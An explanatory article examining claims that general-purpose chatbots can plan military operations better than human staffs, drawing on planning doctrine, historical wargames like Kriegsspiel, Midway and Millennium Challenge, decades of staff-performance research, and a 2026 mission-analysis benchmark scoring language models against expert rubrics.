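# Can general-purpose chatbots plan military operations better than human staffs? The claim and the evidence

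## What military staffs do, and what the claim about chatbots assumes

A military staff is the body of officers who help a commander turn an order from above into a plan that units can carry out. Staff planning took its modern form in the French army of the Revolution and Napoleon, and the Prussians made the general staff a standing institution in the nineteenth century. Since 2023, officers, analysts and software vendors have argued that general-purpose chatbots can take over part of this work, and the boldest of them expect the staff in its present form to disappear. A general-purpose chatbot is a commercial assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that is built on a large language model (LLM) and not made for military work. Whether a chatbot could plan better than a staff depends a good deal on what "better" means, and people often use the word to mean different things.

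The claim matters most at the operational level of war, which covers campaigns and major operations. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, describes it as the link that translates strategic objectives into tactical actions. Brigades and battalions fight at the tactical level below, but they plan in much the same way. A brigade's problem is also small enough to follow from beginning to end.

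### From an order to a plan

A staff divides the commander's problem by subject. In a joint headquarters, which commands forces from several services, J2 handles intelligence, J3 current operations, J4 logistics and J5 future plans. The other sections, numbered up to J9, cover personnel, communications, training, budgets and dealings with civilians. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), compares military operations without such a system to children's soccer, where everyone runs to the ball.

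The sections work together through a fixed series of steps. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)* lists seven for US joint headquarters: planning initiation, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and plan or order development. The Army's version, the Military Decision Making Process, has nearly the same seven steps and begins with receipt of the mission. According to Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, it is meant to help leaders analyse a mission, compare ways of carrying it out, choose the best and produce a plan or order.

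A hypothetical brigade has three infantry battalions, some artillery and some engineers. At 06:00 on Monday its division orders it to hold a bridge so that another friendly division can withdraw across the river. Enemy lead units should arrive at about 18:00 on Tuesday, 36 hours later. When the order arrives, the staff gathers maps and reports and divides up the time. Under an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses one third of the available time and leaves the rest to the units below it, so the brigade must issue its own order within twelve hours, by 18:00 on Monday. Meanwhile it sends the battalions a warning order, a short notice of what is coming, so that they can start to prepare.

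In mission analysis, the next step, the staff states the problem. It searches the division's order for specified tasks (hold the bridge, let the other division pass) and works out the implied, unstated ones, such as controlling traffic on the approach roads, finding somewhere to drag broken-down vehicles, and defending the bridge against air attack. It lists the limits, for example that the brigade may not blow the bridge without the division's permission. It separates facts from assumptions. The map shows a ford upstream, and the staff assumes that rain has made it too deep for armoured vehicles. The staff also names the main risks and the decisions the commander will face later, such as when to commit the reserve. The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* gives this step about fourteen pages, compared with one for planning initiation.

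The staff then develops courses of action, which are possible ways of carrying out the mission. Course A puts two battalions on the enemy's side of the river and keeps the third in reserve near the bridge. Course B leaves only a thin screen of scouts on the far side and defends from the home bank. The tests in the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* include that each course of action must address all the tasks and that the courses must differ from one another, so a slightly altered Course A would not qualify as a second option.

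Next the staff wargames each course of action. A wargame is an exercise in which people, or models in their place, make decisions against an opponent and see the consequences. At this stage it usually involves a few officers around a map. The brigade acts, the intelligence officer answers for the enemy, and the brigade responds. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staffs, offers several methods, including following one avenue of approach in depth and examining a single critical area as a "box".

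In the wargame of Course A, the intelligence officer might send an enemy battalion to the ford, assuming that vehicles can use it after all. Enemy engineers need 90 minutes to get the first company across. The brigade's reserve is 25 kilometres away by road. It needs 30 minutes to get moving and another 100 minutes to drive there at 15 kilometres an hour on a crowded road, so it arrives after 130 minutes, 40 minutes too late. The staff can station the reserve 10 kilometres from the ford, which cuts the time to 70 minutes. It can also mine the ford, or write a branch, an alternative plan that the commander switches to if scouts see the enemy moving upstream.

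In the comparison step, the staff scores the remaining courses of action in a decision matrix, against criteria such as expected losses and ease of supply, and recommends one. The commander approves it, changes it or sends the staff back to work. In the last step, the staff writes the order, which has five standard paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal) and comes with maps and a synchronisation matrix showing which unit does what and when.

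Staffs plan a campaign in the same steps, but with much larger pieces: ports, air bases, months of fuel, and allies with their own governments. The river crossing might take up one line of the plan. Under doctrine, staffs at either level should not expect events to follow the plan. According to a passage of doctrine in the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, the test of a plan is "whether the plan facilitates effective action in the face of unforeseen events". By that measure, some of the value of planning is in what officers learn but don't write down, since those who found the problem at the ford on Monday will recognize it when vehicles turn upstream on Tuesday night.

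### How a chatbot writes a plan

An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A planner gives it a prompt containing the division's order, the brigade's strength, extracts from doctrine, and an instruction to write two courses of action in the Army's format. The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, roughly a word or part of a word. The software picks a piece, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the plan is complete. This process does not require a map, a clock or a fuel table. The model may produce the sentence "the reserve reaches the ford in 70 minutes" because it worked through the arithmetic in earlier text, or because similar sentences are common in orders of this kind, and a reader cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

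Builders of military systems add to this basic loop. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a chosen library for relevant passages and puts them into the prompt; Jensen and Strohmeyer used a collection of over 200 texts, including US joint doctrine and Chinese military writings. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. "Agents" let the model call other programs, such as a route calculator, over many steps. The calculator helps with the arithmetic if the model gives it the right road and speed.

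A chatbot's output also depends heavily on the person writing the prompts. In the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, Captain Regina Ebell, a student at the college, said her team in an exercise there had to refine the output with increasingly precise prompts rather than accept the first answer. Telling a machine what a commander wants is hard enough that the Army Research Laboratory gave its experimental planner, COA-GPT, a shared map that leaders can draw on, as described in the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. COA-GPT was built for military use, so its results are only indirect evidence about general-purpose chatbots.

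### Three versions of the claim

The most modest version of the claim is that chatbots help a staff draft planning documents faster. Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026) make this claim in *Artificial Staff, Human Command*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute based on their experience as captains on a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their plans officer talked through a defence for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed him, and half an hour later the staff had a first draft of the brigade order. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains consider much faster than most brigades manage in such exercises. But officers devised the courses of action by hand at the map, and the captains would bar AI from writing the commander's intent without explicit human validation. Their commander,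 Col. Ryan Bell, also told reporters that the brigade had found uses for AI and areas where it did not want it (Breaking Defense, 2026).

An earlier article, *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023), describes a use that goes a little beyond drafting. A volunteer team from Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the Pentagon and employed Tadross, loaded an experimental model called Hermes with doctrine and open-source material. Students at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting used it in an exercise on deterring an adversary without fighting. They asked it about trade routes, election timetables and enemy submarines, and Jensen and Tadross report that the answers helped the students refine their courses of action. But the article says that the model "augments — but does not replace — the warrior".

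Other reported speed figures are much larger. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters in September 2025 that AI had generated attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff in an Air Force experiment. According to the headline of Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), some of the plans were wrong, and Claude expected people to keep checking them for the foreseeable future. The article refers to "AI algorithms", so the figure is poor evidence about chatbots.

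The middle version of the claim is that a chatbot's plan matches a staff's in quality when experts judge the two. Fewer people say this outright. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI eBook, comes close. According to the item, planning teams in independent tests finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output at least as good. But these were teams of people using a tool for one of the seven planning steps, and the summary does not name the organisation that ran the tests. ExecutiveGov relays an Air Force report that AI beat humans in speed and in other aspects of battle management planning. Those tasks were tactical, such as finding the right weapon on the right aircraft, and very different from writing a campaign plan.

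Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three designs for a future staff and write that smaller, AI-enabled staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than large traditional ones. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude assessed each design against three Chinese campaigns (a blockade, a missile and air offensive, and a landing), and small groups of experienced officers discussed the output. The study did not include blind grading of a chatbot's plan against a human staff's plan, and Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative". The CSIS summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, also records that the Pentagon's AI office supported the work and that Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI.

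The strongest version of the claim is that forces using chatbots' plans would do better in war. Jensen and Strohmeyer come close to it when they predict that AI-enabled staffs will let US forces think and act faster than any adversary. But the staffs they describe still include people, though fewer than now, who audit the machine's recommendations and take over when networks fail. In *Beyond Linear Planning* (2025), Liikola and Blomvall, two officers writing from a Finnish perspective, say that planning by human minds alone has repeatedly proved insufficient on modern battlefields, and they also propose teams of people and AI.

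Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, argues that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of future wars, and that any military that keeps humans in the loop will lose. He makes this conditional on artificial general intelligence, meaning models that match or exceed humans at every cognitive task, and he classes today's systems as narrow AI. Military Times (2026) quoted Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, as saying "let the AI do it". Kendall was talking about decisions to shoot and about an F-16 that flew itself, and he added that one must first be confident the machine does the job better.

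None of these people argues that a force planning with today's chatbots instead of a staff would beat one planning with officers. Official statements, slogans aside, are more cautious still. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force, but that is a goal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. After Maj. Gen. William Taylor said he had been using a chatbot, the Army responded that it was not replacing human decision-making, according to Blaze Media's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*. Even Scale AI says that, ultimately, only the expert judgment of military operators can keep its systems reliable.

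### What each version assumes

A plan can be good in three senses. A fluent plan reads like the work of a competent staff, with the right format, the right terms and paragraphs in a logical order. A valid plan could be carried out with the forces, time, ground and supplies available. A successful plan achieves its purpose against a real enemy. An order that posts the reserve 25 kilometres from the ford and schedules its arrival in 70 minutes may be fluent, but it is not valid if the reserve cannot move that fast. Posting the reserve closer would make the plan valid, but it could still fail because the enemy jams the radios and crosses somewhere else. A poor plan can also succeed because the enemy arrives late, so even a won battle is weak evidence that the plan was good.

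Officers can mistake a fluent recommendation for a valid one. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o. Donovan's first recommendation looked valid but ignored resource limits. The team noticed this thirty minutes into play, and even then one member answered that the machine had said it was okay.

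Wilcox and Metcalf trace the case for AI staffs to two premises. The first is that LLMs suit planning at the operational and strategic levels, and the second is that software agents built on LLMs are acceptable for the art of war as well as its science. They think both may be invalid in the near term. Six narrower assumptions are easier to test than these broad premises.

The first assumption is that the model's output is complete, meaning that it contains what a competent staff would have found. For the brigade, that includes the unwritten traffic-control task and the ban on blowing up the bridge. To test this, experts would list the tasks, limits and risks in a scenario beforehand, then count how many the model and several human staffs each miss. The human count is needed because people also miss things. Wilcox and Metcalf describe another Army War College exercise, on a Chinese cyber-attack,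 in which the students left Taiwan out of their proposals. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither did Donovan's output.

A plan is feasible if its movements, timings and supplies work. Lajeunesse and colleagues found time-distance calculations in their AI drafts that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, along with wrong unit names and invented control measures. A 60-minute underestimate would show the reserve's 130-minute journey as 70 minutes and hide the gap at the ford. Someone would have to recalculate each movement and each fuel and ammunition demand independently of the model. Wilcox and Metcalf also reported poor calculation and geographical reasoning, but they acknowledge that the technology has already advanced, so older findings may not apply to newer models.

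The claim assumes that a chatbot's plan allows for an enemy who adapts. Liikola and Blomvall describe war as always a reciprocal hostile activity, and a list of likely enemy actions only begins to account for that. Testing the assumption requires a thinking opponent who is free to choose, tries to win, and plays against the plan more than once, changing his approach after seeing what the brigade does.

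Transfer is the assumption that test results predict how a plan will fare when real forces carry it out against a real enemy. Lajeunesse and colleagues point out that their tools ran on a connected, unclassified network that nobody was attacking. Kuntz (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, so the gap between test results and performance in operations may be hard to measure. Verifying the assumption would require grading many plans in advance, then showing that the grades tracked results in large exercises with live opponents and, where the record allows, in operations.

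Officers who use a model's plan must catch its errors and still understand the plan well enough to change it under fire. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, makes errors harder to catch. Faster planning may also leave officers with a weaker understanding of the plan. Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that agents put at risk what staffs gain from the painful work of planning. An experimenter could test both abilities by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many a tired staff catches, then taking the tool away and having the enemy move to see how well the staff changes the plan.

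The last assumption is that we have a baseline, meaning that we know how well human staffs plan. An Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, reports that trainers had seen units lose the ability to plan in detail and skip steps when time was short, so "as good as a staff" may be a high or low standard. A proper baseline requires human planners with the same task, information and time as the model, and judges who can't tell who wrote each plan.

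The three versions lean on these assumptions very unevenly.

| Assumption | Drafts faster | As good when experts judge | Better in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Only through the time officers spend filling gaps | Yes | Yes |
| Feasibility | Only through the time officers spend on corrections | Yes, though judges may not check it | Yes |
| Opponent | No | In part: judges see the enemy's moves only on paper | Yes |
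| Transfer | No | No | Yes |
| Use | Yes | Only if officers edit the plan before grading | Yes |
| Baseline | Yes, for time | Yes, for quality | Yes, for results in the field |

Use belongs in the first column because a draft that arrives in half an hour saves no time if the staff needs three hours to find the invented phase line in it. Skipping the check saves time, but it is dangerous because the error stays in the order. Feasibility is the weak spot in the middle column, because a panel that reads the river-crossing order for clarity and doctrine can rate it highly without measuring the road to the ford.

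## How well the older planning methods worked

Over two centuries, armies and navies have used rival officers, umpires, tables of figures and computers to find the mistakes in their plans before the enemy does. A chatbot would have to beat these methods as staffs actually use them, which is often not how the manuals describe them. The historical record contains famous successes and failures but few measurements. Most of the measurements come from research since the 1970s, and they are less favorable to formal planning than its long use might suggest.

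### How staffs looked for mistakes

After Napoleon beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806, reformers led by Gerhard von Scharnhorst began to train a corps of staff officers, who learned largely from criticism of their plans. A senior officer set a problem on a map, each junior officer wrote a solution against a deadline, and the senior officer criticized the solutions in front of the group. On staff rides they did the same over real ground, where officers could inspect the routes they had chosen. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857 and held the post for three decades, thought that no plan was certain beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force. He had the railway timetables to the frontier worked out in great detail and left much of the rest to commanders in the field.

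Kriegsspiel, German for "wargame", added an opponent. According to War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, Lieutenant von Reisswitz of the Prussian Guard presented the game to General von Müffling, then chief of the general staff. In the version Reisswitz published in 1824, two teams wrote orders to an umpire, who moved blocks on a map and told each team only what its own troops could see. Each turn represented two minutes. Tables set how far a column could march in that time, and the umpire rolled dice to determine losses. In the river-crossing example, such a game would reveal that the reserve would arrive late even if nobody on the staff had thought to check, because the umpire would move it at the speed given in the table.

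Officers found the rules a burden, and later Prussian designers developed "free" Kriegsspiel, in which an experienced umpire decides the outcome without tables. This made the game quicker and more dependent on the umpire. According to War Room, some players complained that nobody in their unit knew how to run it properly. Wargamers still have to choose between tables and an umpire for adjudication, which means deciding what happens after each side has moved. Tables treat all players alike but may be wrong about a new weapon, while an umpire can allow for the weapon but can also be lenient with a general.

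Between the world wars, the US Naval War College repeatedly gamed a naval war, usually against "Orange", the code name for Japan. Officers moved model ships across a gridded floor while umpires calculated damage from gunnery tables. Players who raced across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines tended to arrive near Japanese bases with a worn fleet, short of fuel and repair docks. By the mid-1930s the Navy's planners had moved towards a slower advance that seized islands as bases on the way. Historians disagree about how much of that change came from the games rather than from the war planners in Washington. Repeating the games was useful either way, because a fault that appears under many different commanders is probably in the plan.

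Scientists working for British and American commands in the Second World War had records of what had happened, which were better evidence than a game. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a rule that British air defence controllers used to direct fighters towards moving bombers, called the "Tizzy angle" after the scientist Henry Tizard. The controller drew a line on the map from the fighters to the bombers, measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and had the fighters fly at the same angle from their own end of the line. The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft of equal speed reach the point where the courses meet at the same time, and faster fighters get there early. Grossman and Goldman put the interception rate at about 90 percent when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude.

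The physicist Patrick Blackett's group at the Admiralty did similar work on convoys, as part of what became known as operations research. Many naval officers thought large convoys were too dangerous. Blackett's group found that convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5 percent of their ships, while those averaging 54 had lost 1.1 percent. That is about 0.8 ships per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so the larger convoys did not lose more ships. They also needed fewer escorts per ship, because escorts guard the perimeter, and doubling the number of ships doubles a convoy's area but lengthens its perimeter by only about 41 percent. Blackett could work this out because convoys sailed every week and left hundreds of results to compare, but someone planning an invasion has no such record.

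Computers later took over some of the arithmetic. During the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War, US planners used DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool) to schedule the movement of forces to Saudi Arabia. A deployment plan lists every unit and load with its origin, ports and required dates. When a planner changed an entry, DART simulated the movement with the available ships, aircraft and ports and showed what would arrive late. It could handle up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and planners did in hours what had taken days or weeks. Officials at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that sponsored the tool, later estimated that the savings had repaid three decades of the agency's spending on AI. DART checked whether a deployment was feasible but did not account for the Iraqi army.

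In 1991, human planners already used software that checked transport plans against real capacities. A fluent deployment schedule from an unaided chatbot should therefore be compared with plans made using that software rather than by hand.

### When a game gave a warning

Wargames prepared American naval officers for the war against Japan less completely than Admiral Chester Nimitz's famous praise suggests. Nimitz, who studied at the Naval War College in Newport in the 1920s and commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, said afterward that officers had played the war through in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. But the range and power of Japan's oxygen-driven torpedoes also surprised American captains in the night battles of 1942. And when officers have played a hundred games, some game will resemble almost anything that happens later. Judging how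 useful the games were as warnings would also require counting the dangers that players worried about but that never came.

Writers usually cite the Japanese games before Midway as the opposite lesson. In early May 1942 the Combined Fleet played through its plan aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Masatake Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice for an attack by American land-based bombers, got nine hits, and ruled the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga* sunk. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the games, cut the hits to three. *Akagi* then survived, and *Kaga* was still sunk but returned for the next set of games. A month later the Americans sank both ships and two more carriers. Okumiya told the story in a book he wrote with the naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida, and many writers have repeated it as an example of an admiral whose cheating led to defeat.

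Other historians think Ugaki's ruling was reasonable. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway scored no hits on the Japanese carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers sank them. There is also some doubt about the witnesses. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida had badly misdescribed the state of the Japanese flight decks during the battle, so his book is an unreliable source for other stories.

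Ugaki's question seems to have been the more useful warning. According to postwar Japanese accounts, he asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank, and got a boastful answer. Admiral Yamamoto then wanted half the strike aircraft kept armed for use against ships. On the morning of the battle, Vice Admiral Nagumo ordered those aircraft rearmed for a second attack on the island, shortly before a scout reported American ships. If these accounts are right, the staff found the danger and put a precaution in the plan, but Nagumo abandoned it under pressure.

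In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that cost about $250 million, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded a fictional adversary in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then struck first with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation. The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They later restricted what Van Riper could do, and he gave up his command in protest.

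US Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, pointed out that thousands of troops were taking part on a fixed timetable and could not be sent home just because the fleet had sunk in the opening days. That was a reasonable ground for refloating the ships, but it does not justify steering the rest of the exercise. The command conceded in its own report that the controllers had constrained the opposing side so much that the ending was scripted. Van Riper's attack also did not prove that a real enemy could sink 16 ships, because the result depended on how the simulation handled missiles and where the exercise had placed the fleet.

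### What researchers measured

The US Army's training exercises, where observers watched division and corps staffs plan and then fight simulated battles, are a better sample of ordinary staff work than famous cases like these. *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993) reviewed about twenty years of such material for the Army Research Institute. In a 1992 summary from the Army's training programme for these staffs, 64 percent of units had unsatisfactory plans. Across about 20 exercises, 75 percent of units wrongly predicted how the close battle would turn out, and 75 percent prepared no sequels, which are plans for the operation that follows the current one. In an exercise at the Army's staff college, researchers never saw the students consider how they or the enemy might depart from the plan.

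These figures are more than thirty years old and come from trainers, whose job is to find fault. Fallesen also partly blamed the planning procedures, which he found imprecise, inflexible and too long for the time staffs usually had.

Researchers have scored plans in several ways, each with a weakness. Trainers judged whether a plan used the available forces and coordinated their actions. Other researchers asked experts to rate a plan's chances of success. A third measure, from the Army's evaluation system, was the share of a plan's elements (missions, boundaries, schedules and so on) that stayed unchanged for as long as the staff had intended. Six divisions averaged 72 percent on this measure, with scores from 40 to 98. Its advantage is that it uses what happened in the exercise, but a staff can score well by sticking to a bad plan, and loses points if it changes its plan to take an unexpected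 opportunity.

The psychologist Gary Klein, who had studied how fire commanders make decisions, argued that experienced people seldom compare several courses of action, although the formal method requires it. They recognise the type of situation, think of one workable option, and imagine carrying it out to find its flaws. In one study that Fallesen describes, researchers classed 26 of 27 decisions in a battalion's obstacle planning as this kind. At the bridge, a brigade commander working this way might say at 06:30 that the brigade will defend from the far bank, and the staff would spend the morning looking for flaws in that plan instead of developing two others.

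*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) reports two Swedish experiments comparing the army's formal planning method with a shorter one, in which officers develop a single course of action in detail and wargame it. Officers decided significantly faster with the short method. Plan quality was the same on average in the first experiment and higher with the short method in the second. Officers were also more confident in the decisions they made with the short method, and rated it 5.1 for realistic conditions, against 2.7 for the formal one. About 90 percent of them settled on a course of action earlier than their method prescribed. But Thunholm designed the short method himself, and his presentation doesn't give the number of officers or explain how the "objectively measured" plan quality was scored, so outsiders cannot tell from it how large or meaningful the difference was.

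In 2003 an Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, tried a similar method that Klein had developed with John Schmitt, a former Marine officer. One improvised brigade staff of retired senior officers and serving ones trained for two days, then spent five days planning mostly offensive operations in a Caspian Sea scenario. The participants estimated that the method took at least 30 percent less time than the formal process, but some felt that they had rushed mission analysis. The trial is weak evidence about the quality of the plans, because the published findings include no scores for them and no comparison with a second staff planning the same missions the formal way. Klein and other developers of the method also helped write up the results.

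An Army researcher named Lussier ran a closer comparison, which Fallesen summarises. Groups were given a resource-allocation problem. Some compared options side by side, some worked in their natural way, and some picked a candidate solution early and spent the remaining time improving it. The groups that decided early produced much better solutions than the others. The problem was not tactical, though, and Lussier thought side-by-side comparison still suited some situations, especially where the options are easy to specify.

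The formal method took longer, and none of these studies found that it gave better plans. Three neat courses of action and a decision matrix are among the easiest things to get from a chatbot, but they are the part of staff planning with the least evidence behind it. In a study of 26 officers that Fallesen cites, the ones senior experts rated highly spotted more potential problems, worried more about risk and planned for contingencies. The Leavenworth staff took eagerly to an exercise called the "PreMortem", in which planners imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. They moved it earlier in the process each time.

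A good planning score may not predict how well a team fights. In *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams*, an Australian study, five teams had 20 minutes to plan before each session of a computer wargame called Janus. The researchers filmed the teams, scored their planning behaviour from checklists, and compared the scores with the ratio of enemy losses to the team's own. They found no strong link, but with five teams they could have missed a moderate one. The loss ratio also doesn't measure whether a team completed its mission.

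A Swedish dissertation, *Mastering Tactics*, suggests the opposite. Tacticians who followed more steps of a "best practice" model were more likely to win their duels, especially against opponents who followed fewer. The study's correlations cannot show whether the steps helped or whether better tacticians were more likely both to follow them and to win. Both studies concern small tactical contests, so neither gives much reason to judge a campaign's chances by the quality of its planning documents.

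### Why old campaigns make a poor test

Asking a chatbot to plan the Midway operation from the situation in May 1942 would provide almost no evidence of how well it plans, because it was trained on dozens of accounts of the battle. It would very likely give excellent advice, recommending more scouting to the north-east and warning that American carriers might be waiting there, but the accounts already place the carriers there. Telling it to ignore those accounts does not help much, since nobody can check that it has done so. Changing the names and the map, as some tests with disguised historical battles do, makes the battle harder to recognize but leaves other problems in place.

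One of these is the briefing, because whoever writes it for the model chooses what to include and knows which facts turned out to matter. Yamamoto's staff had thousands of reports, many of them wrong, while the model gets a two-page summary. A fair replay would have to give the model the same reports, including the false ones, and the same amount of time to read them. For most campaigns, the full set of reports no longer exists.

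The most serious problem with judging a model's plans against past campaigns is that each campaign happened only once. A model that proposes the winner's plan may be copying it, and nobody knows how a different plan would have gone. Even the plan that commanders used has only one result, so a plan that would succeed six times in ten still had a four in ten chance of being recorded as a failure.

Grossman and Goldman argue that models became good at writing computer code partly because there was so much code to learn from and because answers are fairly easy to check. Warfighting has no large store of good data. Many books cover Midway, but nobody has a collection of ten thousand plans for the battle with the result of each.

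### Whether a poor human record lowers the bar

Someone who favours chatbots could argue that if most staffs in training wrote unsatisfactory plans, and admirals dismissed warnings, a machine could be an improvement without being brilliant. The argument has some merit, since it would be silly to reject a chatbot for making mistakes if the staff it replaces makes more. It also seems that software could help with some of the human failings in Fallesen's review. For example, tired staffs forgot options they had discussed two days before because nobody had written them down.

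Evidence that human staffs plan badly does not show that a chatbot would plan better. If 64 percent of staffs fail a test, a chatbot might fail the same test 30 percent of the time or 90. Plans also fail for reasons that have little to do with the planners' skill. In most wars one side loses, so many campaign plans would have failed even if every staff had been superb. Other plans failed because information was missing or wrong, and a chatbot would have had the same information. Where a senior officer overruled a warning, as Ugaki may have done, he could as easily have overruled a machine.

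A chatbot may also make the same mistakes as the staff, since it learned from what people wrote. Suppose a staff and a chatbot each overlook 40 percent of the serious risks in a scenario. If their oversights are independent, together they miss only 16 percent, and the chatbot is worth having even though it is no better than the officers. If they overlook the same risks, they still miss 40 percent, and the second opinion makes the staff more confident. The Army War College exercise in which both the students and the Donovan system left out Taiwan is one small reason to worry about this. To measure the overlap, experimenters have to record which risks each side missed, as well as how many.

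An average from old exercises is therefore too little to establish how well human staffs plan. Divisions scored between 40 and 98 percent, so a chatbot that scored 75 would beat the average division but lose badly to the best. A fair trial would need equal conditions, blind judging, a new scenario, and several human staffs using their normal software, with their experience recorded. Air Force trials have produced human scores on narrower tasks, but the experiments described here dealt mostly with tactical problems. A campaign plan has to cover months of supply and several governments.

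The choice of human method also matters when comparing speed. Suppose a staff takes ten hours by the full formal process and seven with a chatbot. A shorter method might save as much time without AI. The officers at Fort Leavenworth thought they had saved about that much in 2003 by working on one course of action instead of three. The trial therefore also needs a staff that uses the short method and no chatbot.

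## Tests graded by military experts

Military experts can grade a chatbot's planning without testing it in a war. They can list in advance what a competent staff should find in a situation and count what the chatbot missed, or they can question it as they would an officer. Researchers tried both methods in 2026. The chatbots did well under questioning but much worse when experts counted what the chatbots had missed.

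### Ten crises and 1,257 things to find

The largest test, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), covers mission analysis, the step in which the staff states the problem. Its team, from the companies Scale AI and Data Machines, had planning experts write ten fictional crises set in real countries. Each crisis comes as a packet of ten to twelve documents, including the order from higher command, intelligence reports, lists of forces, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The longest packet has about 243,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures differ between documents.

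In a crisis called Gulf Guardian, the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians, without approval from the UN Security Council. The command must also plan for regime change, but it cannot carry out those plans unless Washington decides to go ahead. If the plans were mixed with the rescue of civilians, Cuba, Russia and China could present the whole operation as an invasion. A good mission analysis keeps the two separate and includes an explanation of the reason for the commander.

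For each crisis, the experts wrote a rubric, a list of 74 to 170 items that a grader marks as pass or fail. The ten rubrics contain 1,257 items, none of which give credit for good prose. About a third concern facts stated in a single document, such as the no-fly zone. Another third require combining facts from several places. The rest concern judgments that no document spells out, such as the tension between protecting civilians and preparing for regime change.

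A finding without which the analysis breaks down is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a useful nuance 2. About one item in eight describes a mistake instead, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and a brief that makes the mistake loses 5 or 9 points. The formula is:

score = (points earned − points lost through mistakes) ÷ points available

A rubric for the brigade at the bridge might have six positive items worth 35 points in total: holding the bridge until the other division is across (9), not blowing it up without permission (9), controlling traffic (5), finding out how deep the ford is (5), deciding when to commit the reserve (5) and choosing a place for broken-down vehicles (2). A brief that covers only the first three would score 23/35 = 0.66. If it also states as fact that armoured vehicles can't use the ford, when the staff only assumed this, and the rubric lists that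 as a critical mistake, it loses 9 points, on top of the 5 it already missed by not asking about the ford's depth. Its score falls to 14/35 = 0.40.

Each model received the whole packet, instructions naming the twelve parts of a mission analysis, and a 3,000-word limit. The researchers ran twenty models at least three times on each crisis. Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with a weighted score of 0.57 and 62 percent of the items right, including avoided mistakes. Grok 4.6 scored 0.54, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.51, and Gemma 4 31B came last with 0.30. Because there were only ten crises, the margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so models next to each other in the ranking are effectively tied.

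Across the sixteen main models combined, briefs passed 58 percent of the items stated in a single document, 49 percent of those that combined several facts, and 33 percent of those that needed inference. Results also varied a good deal between parts of the analysis.

| Part of the mission analysis | Positive items passed |
|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
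| Forces and resources | 41% |
| Objectives and criteria for comparing courses of action | 39% |
| Decision points and places to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander needs for decisions | 31% |

In the bridge example, such a model would probably include the ban on blowing up the bridge. It would be more likely to leave out that the commander must decide when to commit the reserve and needs scouts at the ford to decide in time.

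Most failures were omissions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted failed items by keywords in the grader's explanations and classed about 60 percent as omissions, 8 percent as incomplete and under 2 percent as incorrect or unsupported. Another 28 percent could not be sorted this way, so the true share of omissions may be higher. Briefs also averaged three to five of the listed mistakes, depending on the model, and about two of these were critical. Mistakes were especially common in the section on known facts, where models made the listed mistake 44 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but ranked fifth on overall score, so a brief with few mistakes can still leave out a lot.

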